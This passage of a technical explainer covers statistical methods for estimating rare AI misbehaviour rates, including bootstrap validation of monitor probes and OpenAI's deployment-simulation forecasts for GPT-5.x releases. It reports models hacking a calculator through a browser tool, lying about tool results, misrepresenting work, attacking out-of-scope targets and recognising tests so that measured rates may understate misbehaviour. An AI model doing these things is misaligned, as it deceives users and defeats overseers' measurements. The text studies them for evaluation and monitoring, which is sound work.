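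A single held-out split is simpler still, but it wastes data. Holding out a third of the 20 harmful turns would leave 13 to build the model and 7 to test it, and an AUROC near 0.79 from 7 harmful turns has a standard error of about 0.10. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, advise against random splits in general, because small datasets have too few cases to set any aside and large ones have little overfitting to detect. Researchers can also repeat the split until they like the result. Harrell sees an advantage only when another researcher holds the test data, and considers splitting unstable below about 20,000 subjects. For rare harms that threshold is much too low, since 20,000 turns at 20 per 100,000 would include only four harmful ones.

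### How the methods compare in tests

Much of the case for the bootstrap comes from Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*. They drew samples of 572 to 9,165 patients from the full GUSTO-I data, which gave 5 to 80 deaths for each of eight predictors, and checked each estimate of model performance against the remaining patients. Split samples gave estimates that were too low and varied widely. Bootstrap estimates were stable and had little bias. Ten-fold cross-validation also did well, though it did not suit every performance measure.

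Iba and colleagues studied small samples in more detail. They simulated 80 scenarios based on GUSTO-I, with 3 to 40 events per predictor, and generated 2,000 datasets for each. They built models on each dataset in seven ways, including stepwise selection and several kinds of penalised regression, and treated each model's AUROC on 500,000 new simulated patients as its true AUROC. All three bootstrap methods worked well with 10 or more events per predictor. The table gives typical errors in AUROC with 3 to 5 events per predictor.

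| Estimate | Half of patients have the event | 6% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 0.07 to 0.16 too high | 0.03 to 0.07 too high |
| Harrell | Up to 0.04 too high | Up to 0.01 too high |
| .632 | Up to 0.04 too high | Up to 0.01 too high |
| .632+ | From 0.01 too low to 0.02 too high | Up to 0.02 too low |

The .632+ method had the smallest bias overall but varied more from dataset to dataset. Its typical total error was therefore no smaller than that of Harrell's method, and was sometimes larger with penalised regression. Smith and colleagues also found the bootstrap too optimistic with five or fewer events per predictor, although with two events per predictor it generally had a lower mean squared error than cross-validation. The developer in the invented example has two harmful turns per candidate predictor, so the corrected 0.79 is probably still slightly too high.

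These results come from regression models and may not carry over to more flexible ones. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The rate was 24 per 100,000 visits, close to the flagged rate in the invented example, but the 9.6 million visits included 2,318 events. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and tested it on visits from later years.

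| Estimate | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harrell's correction | 0.878 | 0.861 to 0.890 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.812 to 0.851 |
| Later visits | 0.811 | 0.768 to 0.849 |

The bootstrap also made the forest built on all the data look better than one built on half, which would have misled Coley and colleagues about model choice, since the two did equally well on later visits. They suspect the cause is the overlap between resamples and the original data, which matters more for a model that can fit its training cases very closely. They also tuned the model only once instead of in each resample, which may have contributed. A probe that reads thousands of internal activations can fit its training cases just as closely, so repeated cross-validation is safer for it. Harrell's correction suits a logistic model with a short list of candidate predictors.

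### When resamples contain no harmful turns

If a dataset has only three harmful turns, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them, because the chance of missing all three is roughly e^-3. AUROC is undefined in those resamples, since there is no harmful turn to compare with the harmless ones. About another 15% of resamples will contain exactly one harmful turn. If the dataset has 20 harmful turns, a resample with none practically never occurs.

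Coley and colleagues resampled people with and without the event separately, so every resample contained events. With only three harmful turns, however, one such resample in nine would contain the same harmful turn three times and neither of the others. Ten-fold cross-validation has a similar problem, because at least seven of the ten groups would contain no harmful turn.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation, which Smith and colleagues tested, always gives an estimate. The developer leaves out one harmful and one harmless turn, builds the model on the rest, and checks whether the harmful turn gets the higher score. Repeating this for every pair gives the AUROC. With 3 harmful and 2,000 harmless turns, the developer has to build 6,000 models. The estimate would still be nearly worthless, because an AUROC near 0.79 from three harmful turns has a standard error of about 0.16 even if the developer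 fixed the model in advance.

### An interval for the corrected AUROC

The corrected 0.79 is a point estimate, and more resamples won't reduce the uncertainty from having only 20 harmful turns. That uncertainty alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.12, twice the size of the correction.

Many medical papers report a corrected AUROC with a confidence interval for the uncorrected one. Noma, Shinozaki and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models*, found in simulations that such intervals contain the true AUROC too rarely, especially with few events per predictor. They proposed two replacements. The location-shifted interval is the middle 95% of the AUROCs that the resampled models get on their own resamples, with the estimated optimism subtracted from both ends. It worked well with 20 or more events per predictor and acceptably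 with 10. The two-stage interval repeats the entire correction inside every resample, which means fitting a million models if each stage uses 1,000 resamples. Its coverage was close to 95% in every setting with at least three events per predictor.

Takano and colleagues object that both intervals reflect how well the model-building process would do on average over many possible datasets, whereas a developer usually wants to know how well the one finished model will do. For that purpose, the developer can subtract each resample's difference from the apparent AUROC and take the middle 95% of the results. If the middle 95% of the 500 differences in the invented example lie between -0.05 and 0.17, the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.90. The same 500 models provide both the corrected AUROC and its interval. This interval can be too narrow when there are few events per predictor. In Takano and colleagues'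 simulations, a slower version that also re-estimates the optimism inside each resample generally had better coverage than either of the earlier methods.

The choice of interval matters most for the calibration slope. An unpenalised logistic model has a slope of 1 on every resample, so the location-shifted interval would have zero width. The two-stage interval excluded the true slope far too often, even in larger samples.

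### Unstable risks for single cases

A model can have a good corrected AUROC and still give unreliable risks for individual cases. Riley and Collins propose keeping the models fitted to the bootstrap samples, at least 200 of them, and applying each one to every case in the original data. The spread of the predictions for a case shows how much its predicted risk depends on which cases the developer sampled. Riley and Collins tried this on the GUSTO-I data with seven predictors.

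| Data and model | Average change in predicted risk | Example: original risk and range across resamples |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients, 2,851 deaths, logistic | 0.3 percentage points | |
| 752 patients, 53 deaths, penalised logistic | 1.9 points | 40%: about 20% to 60% |
| 752 patients, 53 deaths, random forest | 4.4 points | 10%: 0% to 50% |
| 300 patients, 21 deaths, logistic | 3.2 points | 50%: 10% to 80% |

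The smallest dataset had 53 deaths, about as many events as the invented example. The penalised model's AUROC stayed between about 0.74 and 0.79 across resamples while some patients' predicted risks doubled or halved, so checking the AUROC alone would have missed this instability. Recalibrating the random forest on held-out patients made it less stable, raising the average change to 6.7 points, partly because this left fewer patients to build it.

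If a monitor stops an agent when its predicted risk exceeds a threshold, the developer can count how many of the 500 resampled models would have stopped a particular task. If 240 would have, the models are almost evenly split and the decision is unstable. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes averaging the resampled models' predictions to get a more stable one. But random forests already average many trees in this way, and Riley and Collins found theirs less stable than logistic regression. Stable predictions can also be wrong. A model that gave every turn the same risk would barely change between resamples, but it would not distinguish risky turns from safe ones.

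### Errors that resampling cannot detect

Every resample consists of the original turns with their original labels. If the developer had treated all 40 of the judge's flags as harmful, the 20 false ones would also be labeled harmful in the resamples, and the corrected AUROC would measure how well the model predicts flags rather than harm. If the original sample left out business customers, no resample will include their turns, so the bootstrap can't detect whether the model ranks them badly.

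Resampling earlier data also can't reveal later changes in the system or its users. Between Coley and colleagues' earlier and later data, the share of visits by patients on Medicaid (the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes) rose from 4.2% to 11.0%, and the suicide rate after visits fell from 24 to 19 per 100,000.

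## Testing forecasts against what happened after release

The direct way to test whether an estimate holds for a new model is to forecast a rate, release the model and then measure the actual rate. How much the test proves depends on when the forecasters finalized their forecast and what they knew at the time.

### Retrospective, outcome-blinded and prospective tests

In a retrospective test, forecasters apply their method to a release whose outcomes are already available. In an outcome-blinded test, they make the forecast after release but before they look at the outcomes. In a prospective test, they make the forecast before release.

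Hindsight can influence even honest forecasters when they choose which behaviours to include, which version of the method to use, which period to measure and how to score the result. Suppose a team tries four versions of a method, three periods and two scoring rules. If each of the 24 combinations had an independent 5% chance of looking successful by luck, there would be a 71% chance that at least one did. Real combinations overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

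| Choice | Retrospective | Outcome-blinded | Prospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Team can add behaviours that came to light only after release | Team may have heard users' complaints about the new model | Team knows only the old model's behaviour in use |
| Method | Team can adjust it until the forecasts fit | Team can use what it learned about the released product | Team has only what it knew before release |
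| Time window | Team can pick the one that fits best | Open unless the team registered it | Open unless the team registered it |
| Scoring | Team can pick the most flattering score | Open unless the team registered it | Open unless the team registered it |

Preregistration closes most of these gaps. Forecasters deposit a time-stamped copy of their forecasts and analysis plan in an archive before they see any outcomes. A preregistered test isn't necessarily prospective, because a team can register its forecasts after release.

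Prospective tests have a different weakness because a developer who sees an alarming forecast may retrain the model or hold it back, leaving the forecast untested. The forecasts that are tested come mostly from models that looked safe, so their errors will tend to be underestimates.

### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI, replays old conversations with a new model. It has five steps.

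1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misaligned behaviour.
4. Add anything new to the list of categories, settle on a fixed judge prompt for each one, and count how often the judge flags the new replies. This rate is the forecast.
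5. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real replies.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking used conversation openings from users of its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking. The method simulates only one reply, so it can't capture how users adapt to a new model over several turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, with roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories: 11 cover disallowed or harmful content, and most of the rest cover deception. It excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex, so the ChatGPT forecasts don't test the method for business customers or coding agents.

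Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 harmless turns per 100,000. If the simulation contains 5 harmful turns per 100,000 and real traffic contains 10, the forecast of harm is wrong by a factor of 2, but the flagged rates would be about 15 and 20, a factor of only 1.33.

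### How close the forecast rates were

Williams and colleagues describe the size of a miss by its symmetric multiplicative error. For a forecast rate r₁ and a measured rate r₂, this is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

A perfect forecast scores 1. If the measured rate is 20 per 100,000, forecasts of 10 and 40 both score 2. The measure suits rates that range from a few per 100,000 to several hundred, but it treats underestimates and overestimates alike.

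Chance alone can produce large errors in rare categories. Suppose the simulation is perfect and the true rate is 3 per 100,000. Two samples of 200,000 turns each would contain about six events apiece, and in roughly one case in ten the two rates would differ by a factor of 2.6 or more. At a true rate of 50 per 100,000, the corresponding factor is about 1.3.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, covering GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2, does about as well as the simulation. Based on the published rates, the log-scale correlation is about 0.87 for the simpler forecast and 0.88 for the simulation, and the median error is about 1.5 for both. The correlation is high mainly because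 some categories are always far more common than others. For example, fabricated facts are dozens of times as common as self-harm violations in both models.

### Predicting the direction of change

Forecasting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than forecasting its rate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, standard tests that use real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the 20 categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases.

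| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Measured rate changed by less | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| GPT-5.4 only, any size of change | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

OpenAI emphasises the simulation's result for large changes in comparable categories, where it was right in 12 of 13 comparisons, or 92%. The key points of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the 92% without mentioning that restriction. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 74% of the time.

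Nine of the 13 large changes also come from the retrospective tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the tests had found no unsafe replies from either model. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 of 10 large changes right and Challenging Prompts gets 7 of 10, so the simulation still looks better, but by less than in the headline figures.

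When Williams and colleagues included all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes. However, the categories were chosen partly with hindsight. Calculator hacking is included because GPT-5.1 turned out to do it, and a team working before that release could have forecast its rate only if the audit had already found the behavior.

### The preregistration history of the GPT-5.4 forecasts

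Williams and colleagues preregistered two hypotheses about accuracy, each predicting that the simulation would outperform a baseline. The first baseline, "no change", assumes that each category keeps the previous model's rate. The second uses rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The researchers set the measurement window at 7 to 21 days after release and chose log loss, averaged over categories, as the score. A further hypothesis, about new kinds of misbehaviour, used the detectable-incidence threshold.

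They registered the first forecasts on 6 March 2026 and describe this as before release. However, OpenAI dated the model's system card 5 March, and the measurement window of 12 to 26 March also implies a release on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because they registered these forecasts before any of the conversations in the window took place.

On 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic, the team registered new forecasts. They kept the same categories, window, hypotheses, score and statistical tests, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The paper uses these April forecasts for its main results. They are outcome-blinded but not prospective, because GPT-5.4 had already been in public use for over six weeks and the team could have picked up hints about its behaviour in other ways. OpenAI's own summary calls the forecasts "pre-registered", which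 is accurate but could suggest that they all preceded the release.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was.

The table gives the results at each stage. A negative difference in log loss favours the simulation.

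| Stage | Compared with | Categories where the simulation won | Mean difference in log loss, × 100,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, first forecasts | No change | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 7 of 9 | -5.8 | 0.13 |
| April, outcome-blinded | No change | 12 of 20 | -7.8 | 0.20 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 8 of 9 | -9.2 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after seeing outcomes | No change | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
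| | Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | -6.1 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore goes through every combination of signs for these differences and counts how many give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and in the final analysis 24 of them met this condition, for a p-value of 0.047. The test treats the categories as independent, although a flaw in the simulation could easily affect several at once.

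The simulation did not beat "no change" at any stage. It beat Challenging Prompts in the final analysis, but Williams and colleagues state that this result is not confirmatory because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The April result has a much lower p-value, but its baseline was faulty. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the measurement window, did not significantly beat either baseline.

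By the log loss formula, correcting the copying error in the rate for fabricated facts accounts for the whole move from -7.8 to +3.2 in the comparison with "no change". This one rate has such a large effect because log loss gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones, and fabricated facts were the most common behaviour on the list. If the team had dropped this category, the final average would have favoured the simulation. They would even have had a defensible reason to drop it, since OpenAI later wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that its judge for fabricated facts has lower precision. Preregistering the categories prevents researchers from making this kind of choice after seeing the results.

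### The forecasts OpenAI published at release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for 11 categories, so anyone can compare them with the rates Williams and colleagues later measured. All figures are per 100,000 turns.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | System card forecast | April forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
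| Harassment | 56.0 | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
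| Self-harm | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Ten of the 11 forecasts in the system card were too low. Their median error was 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the April forecasts and 1.5 for a forecast of "no change". The card also gave rates for GPT-5.2, but the differences between the two models' rates correctly predicted the direction of change for only 4 of the 11 categories. Based on those differences, for example, emotional reliance should have become less common, but its measured rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

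Some of these forecast errors may come from changes in measurement. The card put GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content at about 60 per 100,000, whereas the later paper put it at 89. OpenAI also described the exercise as a pilot and used it mainly to look for very large increases. Even so, the forecasts available when OpenAI released the model were clearly less accurate than those in the paper's main analysis.

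### Why "no change" is hard to beat

"No change" is a strong forecast because successive models from one developer tend to behave alike. For GPT-5.4, 9 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. The previous model's rate also comes from real traffic, so it has none of the error that comes from simulating the product imperfectly. A simulation that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 can't improve on "no change" when rates typically move by less than that.

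The Challenging Prompts estimates are a much weaker baseline. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line relating the share of unsafe replies on these tests to the measured rate, both on logarithmic scales, using three earlier models. They used the line to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a predicted rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For example, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4. On the same nine categories, predicting "no change" would have beaten these estimates by about 95% of the simulation's margin. The simulation's better performance is therefore mostly evidence that tests built from difficult prompts predict rates poorly.

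Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful when rates change. It came closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine. Its best result was for lying about tools, such as inventing a search result. The rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation predicted 198.

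Selecting only the categories whose rates changed puts the "no change" forecast at a disadvantage, because its error in each of them is at least 1.5 by definition. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be. A more practical test is how often forecasts of a large change are right. The April forecasts implied a change of 1.5 or more from GPT-5.2's measured rates in eight categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five. The three failures were harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a fall from 11 to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2.

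The simulation also predicted decreases in harmful behavior better than increases. It was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" for all four large decreases but only four of the seven large increases. These counts are small, but increases matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Developers might improve the forecast by simulating the old model as well as the new one. They can then multiply the old model's measured rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's, which cancels any error that scales both simulated rates by the same factor. The table gives median errors, calculated from the published rates, for the nine disallowed-content categories that Challenging Prompts also cover.

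| Release | No change | Simulated rate | Old measured rate × simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

No method was the most accurate for every release. The simulation helped most with GPT-5.1, when rates moved most, and did worse than a forecast of no change with GPT-5.2. The combined forecast has the lowest error for GPT-5.4, but this comparison is retrospective. To test whether the advantage is real, someone would need to register the combined forecast before a future release.

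### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but changes in measurement have made them hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that the judge would flag about 56 turns per 100,000 for harassment, and warned that the method was still experimental and sometimes significantly biased. When GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI reported that it could not fairly validate the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much that the measured rates were no longer comparable. A developer can avoid this problem by running the old judge and sampling procedure alongside the new ones for one more release.

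For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models and predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and misrepresented work by about 30%. It counted a change as significant at a p-value of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. OpenAI also simulated its own staff using the model as a coding agent, and predicted more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found increases of similar size, which is encouraging, although OpenAI published the prediction and the check together.

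The GPT-6 Astra forecast also concerns internal coding tasks. OpenAI predicted 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so a later finding of a 35% reduction would not contradict the forecast. OpenAI also expanded its misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11 for this release. A fair test would need to apply the same 11 categories and severity grades to Astra's real coding traffic.

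## Why estimates from past data miss the later rate

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, because users or their requests change, because the developer changes the system, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. All of these cause systematic error, which a larger sample does not reduce.

### Separating the environment from the requests

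In deployment simulation, a new model replies to the openings of old conversations. The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because the simulated product was unrealistic, or because GPT-5.4's users asked for different things than GPT-5.2's users had. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own users' conversations.

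| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Simulation on GPT-5.4 openings, against GPT-5.4's real rate | Environment |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2 openings, against simulation on GPT-5.4 openings | Requests |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2 openings (the forecast), against GPT-5.4's real rate | Both |

Let F be the forecast, S the rate in the simulation on GPT-5.4 openings and P the real rate. Then

F/P = (F/S) × (S/P),

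where F/S is the error from changed requests and S/P is the error from the environment. The two can cancel. If the old requests halve the simulated rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right, so one accurate forecast does not prove that a simulation is realistic.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. In a perfectly faithful environment, S would equal P, and only the request error F/S would remain. Across the 20 categories, the largest request error was a factor of about 2.5, while the largest full error was a factor of 21. This assumes that repairing the environment would leave F/S unchanged, which is uncertain for behaviours that the faulty environment rarely produced.

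### The calculator-hacking miss

The 21-fold error was for calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser as a calculator that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 turns under GPT-5.2 to 1.7 under GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2.

Chance cannot explain a miss this large. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is about three flags, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. Changes in the requests account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

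Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such a difference because it requires a tool call. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

OpenAI considers it good news that the environment caused most of the largest errors, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) partly supports this view. It compares GPT-5.5's real rates with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, and reports a median environment error of a factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with chance. But that figure covers disallowed content, so it doesn't show whether the improved simulation would predict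 calculator hacking correctly.

Any developer can run this check before a release, because it needs only the model already in use. If the simulation gets the current model's rate for some behaviour badly wrong, there is little reason to trust its forecast for the next model.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chat assistants. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, networks and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

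Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses;
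- read-only access to network services.

The simulator could also use the original session to reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Reproducing these faults may matter for safety because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The original session helps less when the new model's actions differ greatly from the old one's.

To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 pairs of endings to the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones, in OpenAI's words "just about, within error bars".

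The comparison of rates is more relevant to forecasting than the realism test. A simulator could fool GPT-5.4 in nearly every pair and still omit a tool failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks and provokes a damaging action. GPT-5.4 was also both the simulator and the judge of realism, and a stronger model may detect inconsistencies that it missed.

### Changing requests

Even a perfect environment can't correct for changes in what people ask. New tools, news events and school terms change the mix of requests. In the GPT-5.4 study, the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began.

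Rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each earlier deployment, leaving out weeks with unusually small samples. For the typical category, rates varied more within one deployment than they changed from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only among the most variable categories. They conclude that using the most recent conversations might reduce forecasting errors, though they had chosen a longer window for its broader coverage.

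Some of the weekly variation must be due to chance. GPT-5.2's sample averaged about 27,000 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would be flagged only once or twice a week. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) during these deployments, so the remaining variation did not come only from changes in users' requests.

Week-to-week variation makes the usual interval too narrow for a forecast. Suppose the 40 flags in the invented example came from four weeks of 50,000 turns each, with 7, 6, 16 and 11 flags. If the true rate were constant, the variance of the weekly counts would be about 10, the same as their mean, but the observed variance is 20.7. The excess of 10.7 suggests that the true weekly rate varies with a standard deviation of about 3.3 flags, or 6.5 per 100,000 turns.

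A forecast for one later week has to allow for three sources of variance:

| Source | Variance, (per 100,000)² |
|---|---|
| Sampling 200,000 turns | 10 |
| The four observed weeks may be untypical | 42.7 / 4 = 10.7 |
| The later week may be untypical | 42.7 |
| Total | 63.4 |

The resulting 95% interval for the later week's true rate is about 4 to 36 per 100,000, compared with 14 to 26 from sampling error alone. Sampling ten times as many turns from the same four weeks would narrow it only to about 6 to 34. Even these wide intervals are optimistic, because four weeks are too few to estimate week-to-week variation well and the calculation assumes that the rate fluctuates around a fixed level instead of steadily rising or falling.

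### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have recent conversations to replay. WildChat, a public dataset, contains a million conversations from people who received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 of these conversations, and compared how often the replies were flagged with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic.

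Estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for requests two to three years out of date. It is consistent with the finding that, at least for chat, old requests are not the main source of very large errors.

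Some forecasts were much worse than the averages suggest. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. They also report that errors were about 37 times as large for six agent-related categories, such as lying about tools, as for the others. A few extreme ratios probably explain this figure, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including those six, was only a factor of 3.6. Still, WildChat is clearly a poor source for agent behaviour, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

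Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, presumably because judging that category requires evidence of how sure the model was.

### Changes to the system

OpenAI expected real rates of disallowed content to be lower than its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because the forecasts left out the other safeguards. If a model produces 20 harmful replies per 100,000 and a filter blocks 60% of them, 8 per 100,000 reach users. A perfect forecast of the model's rate would then look 2.5 times too high. The developer has to measure the same rate before and after release, either with the filter both times or without it both times.

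New abilities cause a more serious problem, because past data may contain no examples of their use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, monitoring whole sessions and giving users more control. Replaying short conversations would probably not have revealed these failures, however many the company had sampled.

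### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2, using real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and classified it as ordinary use or a test. Other monitors checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test or showed "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

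| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, but classified simulated traffic as a test no more often than real traffic. The traditional tests were recognisable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

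These results show that the simulation gave GPT-5.2 few extra clues, which removes one reason for simulated and real rates to differ. The rates could still differ, for example because a browser tool that works differently in the simulation can change how often a model misbehaves without making it suspicious.

A detection rate of 100% also doesn't show how wrong a test result is. The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised the tests when someone asked it to classify them, but the model taking a test may not have considered whether it was being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in real use. The measured rate will be too low by a factor of 1.7 if the model recognises 41% of tests, and by a factor of 100 if it recognises 99%. An evaluator who sees signs of awareness in 41% of the model's written reasoning can't tell which factor applies, because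 the model may also recognise tests without writing it down.

Tests can also overstate how often models misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model might, for example, ignore a warning in a test because it assumes that the test rewards finishing the task. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models.

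The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 12% of simulated runs. That rate could be an overestimate for a similar reason. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions.

Newer models make the problem harder. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version showed even more signs of awareness. The reassuring result for simulated traffic comes from GPT-5.2, so developers need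 to repeat the test for each new model.

### The Epic sepsis model

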